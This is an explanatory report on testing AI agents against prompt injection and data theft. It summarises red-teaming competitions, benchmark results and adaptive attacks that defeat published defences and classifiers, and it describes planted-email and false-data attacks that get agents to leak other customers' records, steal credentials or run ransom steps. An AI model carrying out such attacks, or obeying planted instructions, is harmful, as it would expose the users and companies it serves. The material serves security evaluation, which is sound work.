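A single success rate also doesn't show how attacks failed. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) sorts attempts into four outcomes: the model refuses, it delivers some of the malicious content, the surrounding software intercepts the attack, or the attack succeeds. Suppose two versions of the customer-service agent each face 100 planted emails. The first ignores every planted instruction. The second requests another customer's record 40 times, and a permission check blocks each request. Both have an attack success rate of zero, but the second would have leaked 40 records without the check. The company might reasonably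 release either version, provided it knows whether that version relies on the check and, if so, protects the check.

Alpay and Alpay measure something related. Before the model produces any output, they record whether the secret is still visible in its prompt. A written warning to ignore outside instructions leaves the secret visible, so everything depends on the model's behaviour. A filter that removes the secret leaves the model nothing to disclose, unless it happens to invent the same text. If q is the share of attempts in which the secret stays visible, the overall success rate is

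q × p(visible) + (1 − q) × p(removed)

where the two p's are the success rates with the secret visible and with it removed.

Suppose a filter misses one record in ten, so q is 0.1, and the model discloses a visible record in 20% of attempts. If removed records never leak, the overall disclosure rate is 2%. If the vendor then replaces the model with one that discloses visible records in 60% of attempts, the overall rate rises to 6%, even though the filter is unchanged. If the filter caught every record, the rate would be zero with either model.

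### What can leak, and how it gets out

Prompt injection is only one way to extract data, so testers also need scenarios in which someone simply asks for it. The Tencent tool sends requests for six kinds of information: standing instructions, passwords and access keys, the settings of the computer the agent runs on, personal data, retrieved documents, and internal configuration. It separately tests whether a user can obtain another user's data. Yang and colleagues rate the evidence from this test as the weakest because the tester needs context to judge it. For example, a tester who asks an unfamiliar agent for another customer's order and receives one may not know whether the order is real.

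The company avoids this problem by planting false records that it can recognise. Each contains a marker, a string that appears nowhere else.

| What could leak | What the testers plant in the copy | What would prove a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | A meaningless phrase among the instructions | The phrase appears in a message to a customer |
| Credentials | A false password that opens nothing | The password appears in a message, or someone tries to use it |
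| Employees' personal data | An invented home number for a staff member named in a record | The number reaches anyone outside the company |
| Retrieved documents | A marked sentence in an internal note attached to an order | The sentence appears in a reply |
| Other customers' data | Invented customers, each with a unique street name and order number | One customer's details reach another |

The testers also have to state what the agent may disclose, or they cannot tell a leak from a good answer. In the *AgentLeak* scenarios, a typical task involves 29 sensitive fields, and the agent needs only three of them. Two domain experts rated each item independently, and an item counted as permitted only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. For example, a customer who asks about a late order should get the delivery date. She doesn't need her own payment history, and disclosing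 another customer's delivery date would be a leak.

An agent can leak data outside its reply to the user. El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven routes: the final output, messages between agents, inputs to tools, results from tools, shared memory, logs, and stored files. The customer-service agent works alone, so it sends no messages to other agents, but it could put a home address into a query to an outside delivery service or write a whole customer record to a log that the vendor's staff can read. The benchmark can record all seven routes, though its large-scale results cover only final outputs, messages between agents, and shared memory.

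Their standard is strict, because it treats sensitive data as leaked if it spreads inside a system further than the task requires, even if no outsider sees it. This is a reasonable test of whether a company keeps personal data to a minimum. The company should count such cases but report them separately from the attack success rate, since a record in an internal log has not reached the attacker.

### What a marker proves

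A marker in the wrong place is strong evidence of a leak, because the agent is very unlikely to have produced it by chance. If every record has its own marker, the testers can also identify which record leaked. *ClawSafety* (2026) plants five such markers, which it calls honey tokens, in each test case and counts how many appear in the agent's output. In one case, an agent copied all five into an email draft. If an agent needs approval to send email, the testers would record an unsent draft separately from a completed theft, but the customer-service agent sends email without approval.

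The attacker's text must not contain the marker. Otherwise, an agent that quoted a suspicious email while refusing to obey it would appear to have leaked the secret. The same problem arises when testers plant an instruction to end the reply with a particular word, because an accurate summary of the planted document might include that word. Yang and colleagues call this kind of evidence semi-objective.

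The absence of a marker proves much less. Alpay and Alpay stress that an agent can paraphrase a secret, or reveal enough for someone to infer it, without reproducing the exact string. An agent might also encode the secret, so the search has to cover common encodings as well as plain text.

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how much an exact search misses. On 1,000 labelled pieces of agent activity, it raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks. Adding a search for standard formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%, and also adding a language model to judge whether the text conveyed a protected fact raised it to 93%. The 8% is low partly because, besides marked strings, the researchers planted realistic false numbers and facts in plain language, which contained no marker to find. A company that uses a unique street name as its marker would probably catch more, because even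 a loose paraphrase of an address tends to keep the street name.

The language model that acts as judge also makes mistakes. The combined system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless pieces. Most alarms are still correct in a benchmark where leaks are common, and a human expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94. But in a test of 300 attempts with only three real leaks, the judge would wrongly flag about 14 of the other 297 if the same error rate applied to whole attempts. A person therefore needs to check every alarm before anyone calculates a leak rate.

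### Data the agent can reach and data the model remembers

"Data extraction" can mean getting a language model to reproduce passages of its training text, which is sometimes possible, or getting an agent to reveal a record it can look up. These are different problems, and Alpay and Alpay's test covers only secrets that reach the model through retrieval.

Exposed customer records and memorised passages also need different repairs. The company can block the agent's access to a customer's record in its database the same day. Database permissions have no effect on a memorised passage, because it is stored in the model's parameters, and only someone who can retrain the model can try to remove it.

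False records help the testers tell whether data in a reply came through the agent's own access or from the model's training. If they create the records after the developer has finished training the model, the model cannot have memorised them, so any marker from them in a reply must have come through the agent's access. If a reply contains a convincing home address that matches nothing in the test database, the model either invented it or remembered it from training. The testers should investigate and tell the developer, but the address is not evidence of a fault in the lookup tool.

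The distinction is less clear if the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on old customer emails. The same personal details could then be in both the database and the model's parameters, and restricting the lookup tool would protect only the copy in the database.

### Measuring ordinary work

An agent passes every attack test if it refuses every request or is too weak to carry out the several steps an attack requires. To rule out both possibilities, testers have to measure whether the agent still does its job.

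*INFUSE* runs each task with and without an attack, under otherwise identical conditions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports two measures alongside the attack success rate: utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack, and utility under attack, the share of the same tasks it completes when planted text is present. An agent that stops working whenever it meets a suspicious sentence would score well on utility but badly on utility under attack, and an attacker could disrupt its service without stealing anything.

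*AgentCanary* (2026) also scores security and task performance separately. It counts an outcome as unsafe if the safety score is 0.5 or lower, and a task as completed if the task score is at least 0.7. Different cut-offs would give different rates from the same runs, so two agents' rates are comparable only if the cut-offs are the same.

The ordinary tasks should include some that look like attacks. Customers do write "please ignore my last email" when they have changed their minds, and an agent that treats this as an injection will annoy them.

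Runs without an attack also provide a baseline. Alpay and Alpay subtract the rate of violations in harmless runs from the rate under attack. If the agent discloses another customer's details in 5% of attacked runs and in 2% of harmless ones, the attack accounts for three percentage points. The difference helps the company judge a defence against injection, but the company should not use it to make the agent look safer, because the leaks in the harmless runs are also real and would occur without any attacker.

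### Counting 300 attempts

Suppose the testers run each of the 30 scenarios ten times, for a total of 300 attempts. They need several attempts per scenario because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Each attempt is a complete run with a fresh copy of the agent. If a run crashes before the agent reads the planted text, they repeat it, because counting it as a successful defence would understate the attack success rate.

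In an adaptive attack, one attempt may include dozens of trial messages. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds, where each attempt includes a separate round of optimisation. The company should record how many messages each attempt involved, because a 1% success rate with 200 messages per attempt reflects far more effort by the attacker than the same rate with one message.

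Three of the 300 attempts succeed, so the measured attack success rate is 1%. The true rate could be higher, because chance may have kept the number of successes low. A standard way to allow for this is to calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer successes in 300 attempts. Here, that rate is about 2.6%.

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 1%. This is because, if the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

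An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1% and k = 10, this is 9.6%. For 100 emails it is 63%.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the 300 attempts were equally likely to succeed, which the testers have to check. Suppose all three successes came from the ten attempts at one scenario, in which the attacker asks for an invoice and uses a delivery note to seek another customer's record. The success rate in that scenario is 30%. An attacker who finds this weakness has no reason to try the other 29 scenarios, and ten attempts at this one would have about a 97% chance of at least one success.

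Such a cluster is unlikely to be due to chance. If all 300 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, three successes would fall in the same scenario only about once in 1,200 tests. The 30% estimate is rough because it rests on ten attempts, but even if the true rate in that scenario were 9%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 60% of the time.

Counting the scenarios with at least one success does not reveal the problem. The result is one in 30 (3.3%) when all the successes are in one scenario, and three in 30 (10%) when they are spread across three. The company would look safer in the first case, even though an attacker would need only ten attempts at that one scenario to be almost sure of success. The company needs the success rate for each scenario as well as the average.

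Real tests show the same unevenness. When CAISI tried five attack goals, its average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. Some goals must have been much harder than others, because 25 independent attempts at each goal, with a 57% chance of success every time, would almost certainly have achieved all five.

Clustering also raises the upper bounds. In the extreme case, each scenario either always works or never does, so repeating it ten times adds no information, and 300 attempts without a successful attack provide only as much evidence as 30. If the 30 scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might try, the upper bound would be about 9.5% rather than 1%.

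If the company stops the agent from reading delivery notes when it handles invoice requests, and the testers then repeat the weak scenario ten times without a success, the result is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To lower that upper bound to 1%, they would need about 300 attempts at this scenario without a success, as many attempts as they made in the whole original test.

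## What adversarial tests of agents have found

Published attack success rates for agents range from 0% to nearly 100%, and researchers have reported both 2% and 96% against the same defence. Much of this spread comes from differences in testing, such as whether testers reuse old attacks or write new ones, and whether they allow one attempt or hundreds. Most testers try only one kind of attack. A company that wants to compare its customer-service agent with published results needs to know the conditions under which each result was measured.

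### AgentDojo

Many of the results come from AgentDojo, the open-source framework that CAISI used. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the framework with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in one of four simulated workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage; a bank; a travel booking service; or a team's Slack channels. In one kind of case, the user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one of those emails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

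Each workplace has its own stored messages, files and account balances. When the agent stops, a short program checks them, for instance to see whether the money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that this avoids relying on a language model's judgement. AgentDojo also includes runs in which the user directly asks for what the attacker wants, to check that the agent can do it.

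The framework's makers called their attacks relatively simple and suggested that others add stronger ones. A good result on the original attacks was therefore weak evidence in 2024, and it is weaker now because the attacks are public and developers can train their models to resist them. Researchers still test new attacks and defences in the workplaces, which by 2026 offered more than 900 pairings of tasks and attacks.

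### New attacks on the same model

In January 2025, CAISI measured how much difference new attacks make. It tested an agent in a simulated office, running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. The model was then among the most resistant to attack in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote for this model, succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held out for testing. The model and the simulated office stayed the same, so the new attacks account for the difference.

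The team wrote these attacks for the office workplace, but they also worked in the bank, travel and Slack workplaces. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the particular system. The customer-service company's August test used a fixed list of 300 emails, which makes it the same kind of test as the one that gave 11%.

CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average after one attempt and 80% after 25, but the rate varied widely between the five attack goals. The agent often ran a malicious program, but attackers rarely achieved the most elaborate goal, which was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The agent's limited skill may partly explain that low rate, since this attack requires several steps in the right order. A more capable model might complete it more often.

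The study covers a single model that Anthropic has long since replaced, so neither 11% nor 81% describes an agent on sale today. It is better evidence about testing, because the fixed set of attacks had about one-seventh the success rate of attacks that a few specialists wrote specifically for that model.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each scenario had simulated tools, written rules and a definition of success. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and did not know which model they were attacking. They saw the agents' responses immediately, so they could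 keep revising their attacks. Automated judges scored the entries, and experts from the UK and US institutes settled appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model gave way repeatedly on every behaviour that participants tried to elicit.

The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts amount to a success rate of 3.4%, which understates the risk to any one agent. If spread evenly, the attempts come to roughly 1,900 for each pairing of a model with a scenario, including about 64 successes, and an attacker who wants one customer's record needs only one. Many of the failed attempts were presumably drafts of later ones, so they lower the success rate even though they helped produce the successes. The figure also averages over 22 models, and a company that has chosen one of the more vulnerable ones faces a higher rate.

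Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. The organisers selected 4,700 of them for the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single query produced 20% to 60% of the unwanted behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced nearly all of them on most models.

The organisers report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divide successes by user sessions rather than attempts. The same month of attacks had a success rate of 3.4% per attempt and 12.7% per session, and attacks succeeded on 100% of behaviours. The last figure is the most relevant to a decision about releasing one agent, because it comes closest to measuring whether a determined attacker can get in. But it reflects what a crowd could do in a month, and one stranger writing to a customer-service address might give up or attract notice long before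 that. Repeated attacks may also have inflated the 3.4%, since some prizes went to whoever had the most successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse attacks that worked.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable abilities but substantially different attack success rates. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on the others, which suggests the models share weaknesses. A company cannot assume that switching to a newer model, or to another vendor's, will fix a weakness its testers have found.

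Gray Swan later held a competition limited to indirect prompt injection. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against each, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* records no successful attacks for some pairings of a model with a behaviour.

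This may reflect progress since the spring of 2025, when every model failed on every behaviour. But participants also made far fewer attempts, about 470 for each combination of the 13 models and 41 behaviours, and their task was harder because they had to hide the attack from the user. The competition now runs repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, as well as a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the software that customers use.

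### Twelve published defences

Developers add further defences around models, and the papers proposing them often report attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences. Ten address prompt injection, and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and gave itself a large computing budget. It used several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

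| Defence | What it does | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds instructions optimised to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep to its task | Success in every case tried |
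| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful answers | 100% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to flag attacks | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret test task | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
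| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo to succeed, and MetaSecAlign had allowed 2%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited faults in the scoring.

These results refute the near-zero claims, but they don't show which defence is best, because the team tested each one with the tests from its own original paper. They also don't show how likely an ordinary attacker is to succeed. The team's attack software received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt and could use it to adjust the next one, whereas a stranger who emails the customer-service agent sees only the reply, if there is one. The researchers say that such classifiers can stop unsophisticated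 attacks.

On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human result combines the best attempts of hundreds of people. Even so, a company relying on automated attacks alone would have missed some weaknesses that people found.

More recent training methods seem to hold up better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. PIPETTE trains an agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On two small models, existing attacks in AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of 40 tasks, which the team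 had chosen because simple attacks worked on them before the training. That is far lower than the rates in the table, although Nasr and colleagues tested other defences and used more resources.

The same researchers found that a large number of successful attacks can be misleading. They used two automated tools to attack a small model on 560 tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had encountered. In the worst result for the copy trained on the larger collection, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups they tried. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few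 techniques, so the larger collection had more variations but not many more techniques.

A vendor that has tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks may therefore have tested it against only a few techniques. The company could check its list of 300 emails for the same fault by counting the different techniques in it.

### Planted data instead of planted instructions

All the attacks in CAISI's study try to make an agent do a task that its user never set. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack in which the agent continues with its user's task but uses false data supplied by the attacker. The attacker plants text that the model mistakes for information from a trusted source, such as the name of an email's sender.

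Suppose a stranger's email leads the customer-service agent to believe that a genuine customer wrote it. The agent looks up that customer's order, as it should for a genuine enquiry, and replies to the address the message came from. The stranger receives the details without having planted any commands. Choi and colleagues confirmed the first step, mistaking the sender, in two real assistants connected to email. ChatGPT and Claude both named the wrong sender when a user asked who had written a message.

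The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without a full agent around them. The 157 test cases used material such as emails, calendars, comments on software projects and web pages. A model might have to say who wrote a comment, for example. Under attack, the models gave the attacker's answer 31% to 43% of the time for structured records, depending on the model, and 33% to 100% of the time for web pages.

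They then built a complete agent on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and tested it in AgentDojo's workplaces. About two of the 935 existing attacks with planted instructions succeeded (0.2%), compared with 53 of the 108 attacks with planted false data (49.1%).

The two results aren't quite comparable, because the planted instructions came with AgentDojo, which gave developers time to prepare for them, while the researchers wrote the false-data attacks themselves. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests that newly written instructions might also have succeeded much more often than 0.2% of the time. Either way, passing a test against one class of attack is little evidence that an agent will resist others. A company that had run only the 935 existing attacks would have seen two succeed, and might have released an agent that gave way to half the attacks of another kind.

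Adding defences changed the result much less than a buyer might expect.

| Defence added to the agent | What it does | Success of planted false data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a second model to check that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
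| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable tags to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, No Policy | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, Normal | Also tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, Strict | Also tracks indirect influence of outside data | 0% |

Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any of these defences, so a test that used only planted instructions would have made all nine configurations look nearly equivalent. Prompt Guard detected 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 false-data attacks. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the false-data attacks because the agent was still doing what the user wanted. It referred the other 14 to a human reviewer, but only one of them for the right reason.

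CaMeL splits the work between a model that chooses the tools without directly reading outside text and a second model that reads outside text but cannot call tools. In the No Policy version, false data could still cause the second model to pass on a wrong value. The Normal version should have caught more of these values, but the researchers found that the software sometimes lost its record of where the data came from. They regarded this as a programming error and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% figure therefore measures the released software and may understate what the design can do.

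The Strict version stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 35 of its 96 ordinary tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 (86.5%) without added defences. Some of the security may come from the unfinished work, since an agent that cannot finish a task has fewer chances to act on false data. The agent completed 81.4% of its tasks with Progent and 83.3% with randomisation, but both defences let far more attacks through. A company whose customer-service agent could answer only four in ten enquiries might prefer to restrict the agent's database access instead.

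Choi and colleagues also demonstrated false-data attacks on coding and browser agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude in Chrome. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. The coding agents asked the user to approve the harmful step, but the explanation they showed was based on the same false data, so the step looked safe. Asking for approval helps only if the user can see the original information.

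### What developers report

The results developers publish in their system cards are newer than those of most academic studies and usually much better. The tests also differ in who built them and how many attempts they allowed.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's system card | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's system card | 15 | 2.0% |
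| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the figures for Claude Opus 5 from its system card. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

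TechFeed, a Japanese news service, describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the UK and US institutes. In 2025, nearly every model failed the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark within ten queries. The new benchmark replaced it because Claude models had since come close to a perfect score. That is progress against known attacks, but the new benchmark will become too easy in the same way. If the 15 attempts come from a fixed collection, they also resemble a series of prewritten emails more than an attacker who learns from each failure.

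OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of queries in which the model resisted indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as a model trained to find weaknesses in other models before release. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. A model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists an unfamiliar one, much as CAISI's model resisted the older attacks. In its tests of fixed jailbreaks, OpenAI guarded against this bias by taking half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. A buyer should ask for the same precaution in tests of prompt injection.

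Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% are not comparable because the attackers and scenarios differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% within 15 attempts is not comparable with Astra's figure either, because Astra's is an average per query.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched after both cards appeared, puts models from several developers through the same tests. On prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's two Gemini 4 models did best, with Anthropic's models close behind. This supports Anthropic's claim to be among the leaders, though not its first place. Nvidia's Nemotron did worst, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another poor performer, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has commercial ties to the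 companies it rates. Developers sponsor its competitions, and Nvidia helped create 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, though Nvidia's last place suggests that this help did not get it a good result.

Earlier system cards contain more detail on repeated attempts. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. As in CAISI's repeated attempts, the rate rose too slowly for all the scenarios to have been equally hard to break. The customer-service company would want to know whether its own scenario resembles the hard ones or the easy ones.

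The success of an attack depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, compared with 57.1% with safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards, and that attacks in a browser succeeded considerably more often.

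Anthropic has since reported an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, since earlier models did badly in this setting. But if the tested scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, as many as 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable. None of the tested scenarios included the company's inbox, delivery notes or customer database.

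### Evidence on stolen data

Most published attack success rates combine data theft with other harms. Gray Swan's indirect injection scenarios, for instance, also include destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments. But the 2025 competition's organisers reported confidentiality breaches separately. Attackers obtained protected information in 17.1% of sessions overall. The rate was 7.8% when they talked to the agent directly and 29.8% when they planted text in material the agent read.

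The first of these figures is the highest for any kind of harm through direct conversation, ahead of prohibited actions at 4.2%. Rates were higher with planted text for every kind of harm that the organisers measured both ways. But participants chose their own methods and the scenarios differed, so the route may not explain the whole difference. The rates also don't measure how much information attackers obtained, since an agent that revealed one patient's diagnosis and an agent that revealed a hundred would each count as one success.

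In one scenario, which closely resembles the customer-service agent, a medical assistant has access to the records of 100 patients. Its instructions forbid it to look up anyone except the current user or to reveal another patient's information, but these rules exist only as text in the prompt, and the lookup tool accepts any patient's number. Participants had to obtain someone else's record, and they succeeded against every model in the competition. A company that tells its agent to look up only the sender's record is relying on the same kind of rule.

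CAISI has also tested larger thefts. In its January 2025 study, it frequently got the agent to carry out the new goals it had added, one of which was to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. It later found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier than leading US models to trick into handing over login credentials. Stolen credentials can do more damage than a stolen record because the attacker can use them without the agent, and a log of the agent's tool calls will not show that use.

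The models in these studies are older than those in the latest system cards, so the leak rates probably overestimate how often a current agent built on one of the most resistant models would leak. The rates may be about right, or too low, for an agent built on a model like Nemotron or Kimi.

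## How thresholds and deployment gates are set

The customer-service company's test produced three successes in 300 attempts, which puts the upper bound on the average success rate at about 2.6%. All three came from one scenario, where the rate was 30%. The company should set a threshold for what is good enough before the test, because a manager who has seen the results can pick one that the agent already meets.

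### Kinds of threshold

The simplest rule is to refuse release if testers find a single critical flaw. Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* recommends this kind of rule, where the company decides in advance how severe a vulnerability must be to keep an agent out of production. If the customer-service company counts the disclosure of another customer's record as critical, the three successful attacks in its test are enough to stop the release.

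A company that relies on this rule assumes that its testers would have found any critical flaw. The rule therefore rewards weak testing, since a team that tests an agent with only twenty polite emails will probably find nothing. A team can also pass by grading an inconvenient finding as "high" instead of "critical". The company can make both harder by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and defining severity by what the attacker obtained.

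Another rule limits the share of attacks that may succeed. *Control 2.20 — Verification & Testing*, part of an unofficial control set for financial firms that use Microsoft's agent tools, requires an agent to resist at least 80%, 90% or 95% of attacks, depending on which of three risk zones it is in. The document describes these figures as the firm's choice, not a regulatory requirement. Even in the strictest zone, an agent can pass while 5% of attacks succeed, and at that rate an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success.

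A maximum rate makes sense only if the attacks in the test resemble those the agent will face. A team could add 300 crude emails that never work to the company's 300 attempts, and the measured rate would fall from 1% to 0.5% without any change to the agent. A team can also repeat the test until the agent passes by chance. Suppose the limit is 5%, the attacks' true success rate is 8%, and each test consists of 100 attempts. The agent will pass a single test about 18% of the time, but a team that runs three tests and submits the best result will pass about 45% of the time.

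Keeping a record of every run prevents that trick. The company should also compare its limit with the upper bound on the true rate, not the measured rate. Five successes in 100 attempts give a measured rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%.

A company that can't say what attack success rate is acceptable may instead require each version to be no worse than the last. OpenAI ran regression tests like this on GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing, and added new rounds of automated attacks. These tests are good for catching damage from an update, but passing them shows that a version is acceptable only if the previous one was. A new version may also pass because it was trained on the old attacks, so testers should try newly written attacks on both versions. Small declines can also add up. If the company lets each release be up to one percentage point worse,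 to allow for chance, ten releases could take the attack success rate from 1% to 11%. Comparing every release with the same reference version avoids this.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks let them judge their safeguards against other developers' practices. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its required safeguards if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Every developer could satisfy a rule like this while standards fell across the industry.

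Limits can also be stricter for agents with more permissions. Under Microsoft's guidance, an internal agent that answers questions from a fixed set of documents gets a basic scan, while an agent that deals with customers and can make financial transactions gets more exhaustive testing. *Control 2.20* requires a higher resistance rate in higher zones and shortens the interval between tests from a year in the lowest zone to a month in the highest.

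This approach depends on putting each agent in the right tier. A team could launch an agent with few permissions and ask for more later. It could also split the customer-service agent into one that reads customer records and another that receives them and sends email, and each would look less dangerous than the original. The company should work out the tier from the permissions in the inventory, check these against the permissions the agents' accounts actually have, and treat agents that pass data to each other as one system.

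### A single readiness score

An agent can resist every attack and still have no owner, no monitoring and no way to return to an earlier version. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues that capability is therefore different from readiness for release, and proposes an index that covers both. It has four scores from 0 to 100:

- evaluation (E), for how the agent behaved in adversarial and ordinary tests
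- context (Q), for the quality of its instructions, tool definitions and guardrails
- compliance (C), for evidence that it meets the applicable rules
- governance (G), for ownership, approval, monitoring and the ability to reverse a release

With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean of the four:

(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

An agent needs an index score of 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". Some findings, such as a critical safety failure or a tool used outside its limits, are hard blocks that cap the index at 64 regardless of other scores. Missing evidence also prevents release.

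Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, which combined three models, two industries (healthcare and finance), and either a weak or a well-designed context. One set of 25 adversarial turns determined each configuration's index, and ten different turns determined whether it passed or failed. Eight configurations failed and four passed, giving 32 pairs of one passing and one failing configuration. The passing configuration had the higher index in 31 pairs and tied in the other. This gives an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

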